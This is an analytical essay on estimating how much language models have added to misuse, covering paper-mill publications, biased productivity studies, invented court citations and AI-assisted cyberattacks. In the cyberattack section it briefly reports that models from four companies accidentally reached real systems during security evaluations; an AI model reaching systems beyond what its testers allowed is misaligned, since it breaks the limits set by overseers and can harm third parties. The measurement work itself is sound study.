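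The use of templates fits the pattern better. The number of papers using NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease broke from earlier trends in 2023, and the number using FAERS did so in 2024. The sharpest rises for TriNetX and CDC WONDER came in 2025. Spick and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered the datasets at different times. The share of CDC WONDER paper titles containing "trends" rose from 20% to 69% in three years, and most of these studies used the same software and workflow.

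Titles like these also affect the counts. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of NHANES papers with the survey's name in the title doubled to 43%, and the share with "cross-sectional" rose from 8% to 19%. A title search, like the one Suchak and colleagues used, would therefore find more papers even if the total had stayed the same. Title searches are useful for finding papers that follow a template, but they overstate how much NHANES research has grown.

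Incentives help explain where the papers come from. Authors in China wrote 2 of the 25 formulaic NHANES papers from 2014 to 2020 and 292 of the 316 since. But pressure to publish existed in China well before 2021, so it can't explain the timing unless the pressure increased or an easier way to meet it appeared. The surge also extends beyond China. Much of the TriNetX growth comes from American medical schools, with many of those publications intended for conferences.

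Five journals published 44% of the redundant NHANES papers. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that, after the problem became public, PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider NHANES studies that include no additional research. This policy could explain any later fall in NHANES papers. Maupin and colleagues warn that such restrictions may divert weak papers elsewhere, so analysts should also check whether the same authors turn to FAERS or another dataset.

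### How strong the link to language models is

The timing of the surge, the most commonly cited evidence that models caused it, is weaker evidence than it looks. Spick and colleagues treated 2022 as the last normal year, so their forecasts could not reveal a break before 2023. The number of formulaic NHANES papers had already tripled in 2022. The share of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' classifier flagged had doubled about every five years for two decades, so paper-mill output seems to have been growing for much longer in other fields.

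Growth was also limited to fewer datasets than one would expect if chatbots made all papers easier to write. From 2022 to 2025, the median growth in papers per dataset was only 1.2-fold. Papers mentioning "genomics", which the team used as a comparison, grew 1.4-fold. Models were available to people working with all of these data, so something else must explain why papers using some datasets increased so much faster.

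The titles offer some direct evidence of model use. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of FinnGen titles containing "insights" rose from zero to 7.8%, and the share containing "potential" rose from 0.7% to 7.7%. Kobak and colleagues found that both words became unusually common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. But most biomedical papers from 2025 show signs of model use, so finding it in these papers too does little to show whether they would have existed without it.

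Anthropic goes further in its system card, saying that language models appear to have "significantly enabled" the rise in spurious papers. It bases this on what its researchers have seen and on reports from elsewhere. The claim is plausible, especially for papers built on public data. A mill that uses NHANES has free data and ready-made code, so writing makes up more of the remaining work than it would for a fabricated laboratory study. But a template with two interchangeable variables needs little new writing. A model may be most useful for making the copies look different, which matters only if journals check for similarity.

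Models and templates may also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a group of authors would publish 100 papers with neither, 200 with models alone, 300 with templates alone and 600 with both. Removing models would cut output from 600 to 300, so the uplift from models is 300 papers. Removing templates instead would cut output by 400. The two effects add up to 700, but output rose by only 500, so dividing the increase into a share due to models and a share due to templates makes little sense. The uplift from models is still well defined, but estimating it requires knowing how many papers the group would have published with templates alone.

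Spick and colleagues also can't tell whether paper mills or individuals with chatbots produced the papers. If mills were already expanding, models may have added little to their output, but if thousands of individuals started producing papers because a chatbot could handle the code and the English, most of the excess could be uplift. Standard fraud checks do little to separate the two cases, because these papers rarely contain tortured phrases and may use genuine data.

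## Estimating output without language models

Counts of papers show that output rose after ChatGPT's release, but not how many of the extra papers people would have written anyway. One way to estimate this is to compare authors who started using language models with similar authors who didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Suppose a text detector classifies some authors as having begun to use a language model. These adopters published an average of 4 papers a year before adoption and 6 afterwards, while non-adopters went from 5 to 6 over the same period. If the adopters' output had grown by 20%, as the non-adopters' did, they would have published 4.8 papers a year. The estimated effect is therefore a 25% increase (6 / 4.8), whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 50%.

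The two groups can start at different levels of output, because the method assumes only that their output would have grown at the same rate without models. Nobody can observe that, though it is more believable if the two groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. Researchers also need to know when each author started using a model. Authors rarely disclose this, so researchers infer the date from the text, which causes a serious problem.

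### A large rise after the first flag

The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024, and used differences in word frequency to flag abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted authors as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract onward, and compared them with similar non-adopters. They left out the core AI fields, where rapid growth could have distorted the results.

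| Archive | Preprints | Rise associated with adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 59.8% |

The rise was larger for authors who probably find it harder to write in English. It ranged from 43.0% to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is consistent with models saving authors time on writing. But the team said the study doesn't establish cause, and warned that the apparent date of adoption might depend on how much an author publishes.

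### How the dating rule creates a rise

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (May 2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed that this dependence produces an apparent rise even if models have no effect.

If an author's output varies at random around a steady average, the first flagged paper tends to fall in an unusually busy month. With a detector that flags 14.7% of papers, a month with one paper has a 14.7% chance of containing a flagged one, and a month with five papers has a 55% chance. The chart in *Science* left out the month of the first flag. When Renault and colleagues restored it, using the original team's code, the chart showed a sharp spike in output.

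Leaving out the busy month doesn't solve the problem, because the month before it, which serves as the baseline, is biased in the other direction. By definition, the baseline month contains no flagged paper, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers of any kind.

The size of the bias is easy to derive if papers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Let μ be the author's average number of papers a month, and p the flag rate, meaning the chance that the detector flags any one paper. On average, an ordinary month has μp flagged papers and μ(1 − p) unflagged ones. Under a Poisson distribution the two numbers are independent, so a month with no flagged papers still has the usual number of unflagged ones:

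*average output in the month before the first flag = μ(1 − p)*

Later months can contain both kinds of paper, so average output returns to μ. Studies of this type report the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

*spurious effect = ln[μ / μ(1 − p)] = −ln(1 − p)*

The author's average output cancels out, leaving only the flag rate. At p = 0.147, the rate that Kusumegi's team later reported for its detector, the spurious effect is −ln(0.853), or 0.159 log points. That is a false rise of about 17%, since e^0.159 is 1.17. For an author who averages six papers a year, the months would look like this:

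| Month | Average number of papers |
|---|---|
| Just before the first flag | 0.43 |
| Month of the first flag | 1.46 |
| Any later month | 0.50 |

Subtracting the change among non-adopters doesn't remove the bias. Authors whom the detector never flags have no flagged papers in any month, so their output is equally low throughout and there is no jump to subtract. The bias appears even when average output is flat, although Wang and colleagues describe the objection as applying to authors whose output was already rising.

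Renault and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 100,000 authors over 30 months, 1,000 times, with adoption set to have no effect. When they dated adoption by the first flag, the standard statistical test found a positive effect in 99.8% of runs. When they used random dates, it did so in 4.9%, about the 5% expected by chance. With 100,000 authors even a small bias will be statistically significant, so the 99.8% shows how reliably the bias appears, not how large it is.

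The team then rebuilt the arXiv study from public data and replaced the detector with flags that carry no information about model use.

| How the team dated adoption | Average later effect, in log points |
|---|---|
| Model-text detector (the replication) | 0.36 |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| First randomly flagged paper | 0.30 |
| Model-text detector, applied to January 2020–June 2022 | 0.11 |

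Dating adoption by words such as "paper", which don't make anyone more productive, gave as large a rise as dating it by model use. This weakens the model-use result less than it appears to, because the flags differ in how often they occur. The random flags gave 0.16 when they marked 10% of papers, 0.31 at 20% and 0.44 at 30%, so a common word will produce a large effect simply because it is common. The result for 2020–2022 is smaller because the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT existed.

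A better detector would not remove the bias. Even if it made no errors, p would be the true share of model-assisted papers, and the formula would still apply. At a share of 50%, it would give a spurious doubling of output. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that most biomedical papers now involve a model, so this design would be even more misleading on recent data.

The problem is less severe when the outcome isn't a count of papers. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) dates adoption in the same way but studies the kinds of work that authors cite. It measures a proportion in each paper, so a month with many papers doesn't automatically raise the result.

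RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay, reports that the journal *PNAS* has since published the comment. The published version adds an "inverted treatment" test, which produces a similar rise.

### How much of the rise survives

The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the bias exists but dispute that it explains their result. They compared their detector with random flags that marked the same share of papers, 14.7%. The detector's effect was larger by 0.119 log points, or about 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.068 to 0.169 log points.

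With a stricter version of the detector, which flagged only 5.4% of papers, the estimated effect exceeded that of its random counterpart by a wider margin, 0.183 log points. In the *Science* study, stricter thresholds had given smaller effects, which Renault and colleagues took as a sign of the bias. Once the bias is subtracted, the effect grows as the detector picks out clearer cases of model use. A real link between models and output would produce this pattern, which is probably the best evidence in the reply.

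The two teams' numbers are closer than their conclusions. Random flags gave 0.16 at a 10% rate and 0.31 at 20%, so at 14.7% they would give roughly 0.23. Subtracting this from the replication's 0.36 leaves 0.13, close to the excess of 0.119. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the replicated rise would have appeared with a random flag, which is hard to reconcile with the reply's description of the bias as small relative to the association.

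Kusumegi and colleagues argue that random flags overstate the bias. If models make adopters more productive, adopters will write more papers and so collect more random flags, and part of the real effect will appear in the placebo. Adopters were indeed 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the randomly flagged authors as expected by chance. The formula avoids this problem and gives a smaller bias of 0.159, but it assumes that papers arrive independently. Authors often post several at once, which makes the bias larger. The true figure is probably between 0.159 and 0.23.

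The team also tried designs that don't depend on the month before the first flag, which has few papers. In one, they identified adopters by their flagged papers from 2023, then compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17.3% with the ordinary threshold and 25.1% with the stricter one. The first figure is close to the spurious 17% only by coincidence. When the team applied the same procedure to data from before ChatGPT, output changed by −0.9% and 0.0%. But this comparison has no control group, so anything that raised researchers' output generally between 2022 and 2024 would count as an effect of models.

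Another design kept a control group but matched it more strictly. For each month, the team matched newly flagged authors with authors who had posted the same number of papers that month but had none flagged so far. Both groups had the same history of unflagged months, so the bias should cancel out. The remaining difference in output was 0.068 log points, or about 7%. If models do raise output, this is an underestimate, because some of the controls adopted models later and raised their group's average.

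Two further checks pointed in the same direction. Authors whose abstracts scored higher on the detector in one quarter posted more papers in the next. When the team flagged the highest-scoring papers, the rise was larger, by up to 15.3%, than when it flagged the same small share of lowest-scoring papers. This is compatible with the finding that any flag produces some rise, because this check compares the sizes of the two rises.

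Renault and colleagues showed that the rise in the original chart is not evidence of a productivity effect, since a similar rise would appear without one. The reply shows that an association remains after the dating problem is removed, though for arXiv it seems to be between 7% and 25%, not 36%.

Neither team claims to have shown that models cause the extra output. A researcher who needs more papers for a promotion may start several projects and begin using a chatbot for the same reason. The tests on data from before ChatGPT can't rule this out. They check whether timing alone makes the method produce a false rise, but none of the authors in those years had chosen to adopt a chatbot.

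### More papers, more text to classify

In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) report even larger increases among social and behavioural scientists, and in journal articles instead of preprints. They chose twelve word stems, such as "delv" and "showcas", that had at least tripled in frequency between 2021 and 2025. They classified an author as a model-assisted writer if words with these stems made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired 53,709 such writers with the same number of comparison authors who had similar publication records, career lengths and fields.

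| Definition of a model-assisted writer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the marker words | 19% | 42% | 72% |
| More of the marker words and a more varied vocabulary | 12% | 35% | 68% |

The percentages are increases in output relative to the comparison authors. The matched authors averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so the 72% increase amounts to about 0.46 extra papers per author per year.

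The formula −ln(1 − p) doesn't apply here, because the study uses 2022 as the baseline for everyone and doesn't estimate when each author started using a language model. A related objection is that an author who publishes more after 2022 gives the classifier more text in which to find a marker word. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their estimates upwards.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all authors publish one paper after 2022 and half publish five, for reasons unrelated to models. Each paper has a 20% chance of containing a marker word, and no author used such words before. The method would classify 20% of the first group as model-assisted, but 67% of the second (1 − 0.8⁵). Authors classified as model-assisted would then average 4.1 papers and the others 2.2, an 89% gap even though models had no effect on output. Matching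 authors on output before 2022 wouldn't help, because they differ only in how many papers they published later.

Real authors' output may vary less than this, so the example can't show how much of the 72% is spurious. But the marker words were most common in 2025, so an author with many papers that year was especially likely to be put in the model-assisted group. Part of the year-to-year growth from 19% to 72% could therefore come from how authors were classified.

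The team tried several other definitions, and the 2025 estimate stayed between 52% and 88%. The lowest figure comes from classifying authors only by papers they wrote alone. This addresses the possibility that a co-author used the chatbot, but an author with more solo papers still supplies more text. A better test would repeat the whole procedure with words unrelated to models, as Renault's team did. If those words also predicted a large rise in output, the method itself would be producing the rise.

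### Why authors' output is a poor measure of fraud

Even a perfect estimate of how models affect researchers' output would not measure misuse uplift. If an honest author uses a model to write 15% more papers, none of that increase is misuse. Assuming that paper mills also gain 15% would be a guess, because a mill whose main difficulty is getting past editors may gain far less from help with writing.

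Counting papers per author is also a bad way to measure a mill's output. A mill's papers carry its customers' names, so if it doubled its output by finding twice as many customers who each bought one place, the number of papers per author would not change. Many customers would also be missing from the data. Filimonovic and colleagues included only people who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the main replication by Renault and colleagues required at least four arXiv papers from 2018 to 2021. Someone who buys a first publication to finish a degree would appear in neither sample.

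These missing authors may matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues found that 51% of the SSRN authors who cited non-existent works had no earlier publications, as did 32% of those on arXiv. Authors who cited such works had caught up with their peers' output by 2025, which is the closest the evidence comes to linking a trace of possible misuse with output. But an author who writes more papers has more chances to include an invented reference, so the way the study selected its authors could explain some of the catching up.

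A similar difficulty arises in *Return of the solo author* (2026). It found that single-authored papers had long been in decline but became more common after ChatGPT's release, especially among preprints. Researchers may be using models in place of co-authors, or people may be mass-producing papers alone. The study leaves distinguishing between these explanations to future work.

Submission counts include first-time authors and don't require anyone to determine when authors started using language models. Wang and colleagues describe a study of one management journal, *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Most of the increase came from manuscripts that a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, annual growth in submissions rose from 25% to 59%. These figures show how much extra work reviewers face, but they are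 again before-and-after comparisons and don't separate fraudulent manuscripts from honest ones.

### Natural experiments

All these studies share the weakness that authors choose whether to use a model. A randomised trial would solve this, but researchers could not reasonably assign chatbot access to paper mills at random. The alternative is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes some people's access to a model for reasons unrelated to their plans.

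*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, argues that a sudden loss of access is better than gradual adoption for estimating output without a model, because users don't choose when it happens. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied one such loss, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, by comparing the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So we can't assume that losing a model reduces output, even for people who had been using it.

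Banning a language model also doesn't reliably stop people from using it. Research by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, which Filimonovic and colleagues cite, found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibited it. Paper mills have at least as much reason as scientists to get round a ban, so comparing mills in countries with and without official access would reveal little about their output without language models.

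Outages are harder to avoid. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used interruptions listed on OpenAI's status page to study students who submitted model-written answers. For each question, it added up the seconds of interruption between a student's first and last submissions. Because outages changed what students could use regardless of their ability, the paper could estimate how copying from ChatGPT affected their learning. The same approach could show whether students copy less when the model is down, although a measure based on similarity to ChatGPT's answers would miss those who copied from a friend. Most outages are too short to show what paper mills would produce without a chatbot, because a mill that loses access for three hours can finish the manuscript the next day.

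Staggered access allows a longer comparison. OpenAI began a pilot in July 2026 that gave researchers free use of ChatGPT, and *科学家拿AI干什么？* (孙, 2026) reports that the company planned to open a larger round on 23 November. The first 50,000 eligible applicants would receive free subscriptions for themselves and two collaborators each. Applicants who just missed the limit should be much like those who just made it, so comparing their later output could be informative, and would be better evidence than the pilot participants' own estimate that AI makes them about 1.9 times as efficient. But it would measure the effect of a free subscription on people who could already use or buy a chatbot, and a mill that sells authorship for hundreds of dollars can easily buy its own subscription.

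Changes in what models refuse to do may be the most promising events for studying paper mills. Suppose a developer makes its model much stricter about fabricated results, and monthly submissions then fall from 100 to 70 at each mill that relied on that model and from 100 to 90 at each mill that relied on other models. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the change prevented about 20 submissions a month at each affected mill.

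No published study appears to have estimated a paper mill's output in this way. To do so, researchers would need:

- papers grouped by mill on evidence other than wording, such as authorship advertisements or co-authorship networks
- the submission date of every manuscript, including rejected ones, with repeat submissions of the same paper counted once
- a measure of how much each mill relied on the affected model before the change

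Publishers hold the submission records, and the STM Integrity Hub already brings together manuscripts from many of them. AI companies hold the best records of who used which model. Researchers would have to measure each mill's reliance on a model before the period in which they measure its output. Otherwise, they would repeat the mistake of counting a mill as a user because it had a busy month.

Customers could still bias the comparison by moving between mills. Suppose 20 customers leave the affected mills for their competitors, so that submissions fall from 100 to 80 at the affected mills and rise from 100 to 120 at the competitors. Difference-in-differences would suggest that the refusals had prevented 40 submissions at the affected mills, although the total had not changed. Researchers would therefore need to track total submissions as well as the gap between the groups.

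The result would also apply to only one model, whereas misuse uplift compares the actual world with one that has no language models. If the mills switched to another model within a week, the estimated effect would be close to zero, even if they could have produced very little without any model. The developer could still use the result to see how much its own refusals achieve while alternatives exist.

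The small number of mills may be the hardest limit. The advertisements that Richardson and colleagues collected came from only seven businesses. If three of them had relied on the affected model, they would be one of 35 possible groups of three. Even the most extreme result, in which those three had the largest falls in output, would therefore occur by chance about 3% of the time.

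## What made fraud in publishing measurable, tested on court filings and cyberattacks

Every method so far has relied on features that scientific publishing happens to have. Each of the six most important features is necessary for a particular measurement.

Published papers stay publicly available, so researchers can run new detectors on old ones. If the product of misuse disappears, investigators can count only what they recognised at the time. Nobody can then apply a new detector to earlier years, so an improvement in detection looks like a rise in misuse.

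Databases also give a good estimate of the total number of papers. Without that total, analysts can't tell whether the share of fraudulent papers is rising or fraud is only growing along with publishing as a whole, and they can't correct for a detector's errors.

Publishing records go back long before language models. Older papers show the earlier trend and provide text that no chatbot wrote, which researchers need to test detectors. Researchers would lack both in a field whose records begin in 2023.

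To attribute misuse to language models, analysts depend on errors that people and other software rarely make, such as references to works that do not exist. Without such errors, analysts may be able to count cases of misuse but not tell how many involved a model.

Outsiders can check individual papers, but they can't estimate how many cases in a count are wrong if only the organisation that did the counting can see the evidence. Publishers' screening totals already have this problem.

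Finally, publishers rule on cases and record the result. Scancar and colleagues, for instance, used retractions to train their detector. In a field without rulings, researchers have only suspected cases, and they can't use those to measure a detector's sensitivity.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots can invent decisions as easily as they invent papers. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

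Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database held 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that a court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some unconfirmed cases at his discretion. The British list described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) mixes suspected and confirmed cases, so the two totals aren't comparable.

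The counterfactual is unusually simple for court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that fabricated citations existed before language models but were rare, and gives an example from 2009. Models therefore account for nearly all the confirmed cases, and the total is a reasonable minimum for the number of such filings they have added. This is not true of paper mills, which were already growing quickly before ChatGPT.

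These filings are less clearly misuse. About 60% of the US cases in June 2026 involved people who represented themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Many of them may not have known that a chatbot can invent a case. An invented citation wastes a court's time whatever the intent, but without a chatbot the same person might have wasted as much time with a muddled argument that cited nothing.

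### How many filings are at risk

A count of 2,334 could mean that invented citations are very rare or that courts rarely catch them. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells legal software, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. Those court cases contain some 200 million filings.

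A filing can contain a citation invented by a model only if it cites legal authorities and someone wrote it with a model's help, which is probably not true of most of these filings. If it is true of 10% of the 200 million, the documented rate among those filings is one in 21,000, and if it is true of only 1%, the rate is one in 2,100.

Researchers have tried to measure part of this denominator with text detectors. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, sampled 1,600 US federal court complaints, the documents that open a civil case. A detector found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the detector is proprietary and that the accuracy benchmark the study cites did not include legal text. But in the study, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints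 from before ChatGPT, so false alarms explain little of the rise.

State courts are harder to assess. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in over a third of the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. However, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method on filings from Charlotin's database, so it looks for text like that of people judges had already caught. It may miss people who carefully edit a chatbot's draft.

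Court records also provide a good baseline for measuring whether models have led more people to go to court without a lawyer. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, and *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%. If the number of cases with lawyers on both sides had stayed the same, the rise from 11% to 16.8% would mean 63% more self-represented cases.

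The rise is concentrated in areas such as consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts, and nearly absent from patent and securities cases. That pattern and the flat baseline make language models a likely cause. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation, because everyone gained access to the models at once, which left no control group. People have a right to represent themselves, so the rise is good evidence of uplift in legitimate use, not misuse.

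### What the lists leave out

UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's US total in early June 2026 with the number of decisions that carried a warning about unverifiable citations on Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of American law.

| List | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

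Westlaw's and Charlotin's lists have similar numbers of federal cases, but Westlaw's has fewer than half as many state cases. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, yet they account for only a third of Charlotin's US cases. The recorded rate per case is roughly 19 times as high in federal courts. Some of this gap may be real, because many state cases are simple and may need few citations, but the disagreement between the lists suggests much of it comes from poor records.

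Overlapping lists can sometimes show how many cases all of them missed. If two lists are independent, the share of one that also appears on the other estimates how complete the other is:

*estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both*

Suppose 800 cases appeared on both Charlotin's list and Lexis's. The estimated total would be 1,058 × 889 / 800, or about 1,176. The two lists together would contain 1,147 cases, so about 29 would be on neither. The true number would probably be higher, because a case that attracts attention is likely to reach both lists. This method also estimates only the number of written rulings, which excludes invented citations that no judge noticed or that a judge dealt with in a conversation with the lawyers.

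### Why the court count is falling

Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and the fourth quarter had reached only 117 by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The latest fall is probably due in part to rulings being found late. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly totals go by the date of the ruling and the second quarter's cases were evenly spread, only about 700 of them were decided in that period. The other roughly one in five were older rulings that Charlotin found late, and the recent totals should rise as he finds more.

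Better models are a plausible cause of the rest, but in the past the number of cases has not followed the error rate. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Confirmed court cases increased throughout, presumably because far more people were using chatbots. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

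People have also become better at checking citations. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing citations with court records. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May to require verification of cited authorities. Judges may also write fewer rulings about invented citations now that they are no longer new.

The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to find than invented cases. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs, GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of them, but its F1 score of 55%, which combines recall and precision, implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. False quotations are also weaker evidence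 of model use, since lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots. If false quotations replace invented citations, Charlotin's count could keep falling while model errors mislead just as many courts.

### Cyberattacks

When attackers break into a computer system, the victim usually holds the evidence but may never notice the break-in or may prefer not to discuss it. Attackers hide their identities and methods, and nobody knows how many attacks take place. The main public evidence is therefore official statements and breach reports.

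In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks that combine automated hacking software with language models. The agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figures, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the software's advantages were speed, thoroughness and low cost. If so, any uplift would come mainly from attackers doing more of what they already did.

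Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true, because attackers may be using models in attacks they would have carried out anyway. The later statement may also reflect incidents that took weeks to investigate.

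The new attacks are easy to detect for now because the software is noisy on a network. The noise helps defenders, but it is weak evidence that a language model was used, since older scanning tools are noisy too. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The number of recorded attacks could then fall for the same reason that "delve" became less common in abstracts.

Even a perfect count of break-ins by AI would overstate misuse if it included accidents in testing. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from four companies accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

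Japan's regulator publishes numbers. Businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) make it possible to calculate daily rates:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
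|---|---|---|
| April 2025–March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April–August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

At September's pace, there would have been about 162 reports in those 16 days, 668 fewer than there were. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the figures don't show what caused it. *Double Trouble* describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office presented AI use only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026).

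A legal duty to report makes such a series more complete than one based on voluntary reports. But each report counts one business that lost data, so a single break-in at a company that stores data for 200 shops could produce 200 reports. News of large breaches may also prompt other firms to check their systems and discover older breaches. And attackers may have started targeting Japan more, which the hacking group Qilin has called one of the countries with the weakest computer security, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*.

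The regulator could rule out some of these explanations by sorting reports by the date of the break-in and grouping those with a common source. The effect of language models would still be hard to isolate, because attackers everywhere gained access to similar tools. One possible test is to compare attacks that depend on deceptive messages in Japanese with attacks that need no Japanese. If models helped foreign criminals write convincing Japanese, the first kind should have grown faster.

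The number of reports is also a poor measure of harm. Incidents between April and mid-October exposed the records of about 260 million people, counting people once per incident. Six of these incidents, or 0.3%, each affected more than 10 million people, so together they account for at least 60 million, nearly a quarter of the total.

The FBI's warning of 5 December contains less information about quantity. According to Newsweek, the agency said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. This is evidence that such attacks happen. Agencies often issue warnings before anyone has measured the problem, so that people can protect themselves.

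| Property | Scientific publishing | Court filings | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is public and lasting | Yes, once published | Mostly in US federal courts; patchy elsewhere | No; victims hold the evidence |
| Total is known | Roughly | For federal cases, but not for filings at risk | No |
| Records predate models | Yes, by decades | Yes | Some, but incomplete |
| Errors peculiar to models | Some, and fading | Invented citations, now giving way to subtler errors | Few |
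| Outsiders can check a case | Usually | Yes, with access to legal databases | Rarely |
| Someone rules and records it | Sometimes, often years later | Yes, if a judge notices | Rarely |

### What AI companies can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models, drawing on evidence that breach counts lack. A company can read the prompts, see which accounts sent them and look for links between accounts, so it doesn't have to infer model use from a finished product. The reports mostly describe selected operations that the company found and disrupted.

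Providers usually know much less about what happened next. A provider can see that someone asked for a deceptive email, but not whether anyone believed it. The number of accounts it closes doesn't fill this gap, because one group may open 50 accounts and, once those are closed, return with 50 more. Closures may also rise because the provider hired more investigators, even though misuse hasn't changed. Outsiders can't check how many cases the provider missed, or why it published some and not others.

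Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, do not appear in these records unless the user also has an account with a provider. This may be a large gap, since the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. When people buy access through a reseller, the provider may see one customer where there are hundreds.

Provider reports could therefore show a decline while misuse grows. Suppose 100 criminal groups use a company's model and 20 use open-weight ones. The company tightens its controls, and a year later 60 groups use its model and 100 use open-weight ones. The company sees a 40% fall in misuse of its own model, although the total has risen from 120 groups to 160.

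Complete records of prompts would contain clues that a finished product lacks about what users could have done without the model, though they would not measure uplift either. A user who pastes in working code and asks for small improvements could probably have managed without the model, while one who needs help with every step probably depends on it much more. Providers could also see which users stopped after a refusal, but not whether they went to a competitor.

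### Joining the two kinds of record

Publishers, by contrast, see the manuscript, the reviews and any retraction, but rarely the prompts. Joining their records with records of prompts would connect requests to their outcomes.

Suppose a publisher has 500 papers that match advertisements selling authorship, and 500 ordinary papers from the same journals, countries and years. A language model provider searches its stored conversations for long passages from each paper and finds matches for 300 of the advertised papers and 150 of the ordinary ones. At least 300 of the advertised papers then involved a model, and the true number could be higher because the other 200 may have been written with another company's model or an open-weight model, or edited too heavily to match.

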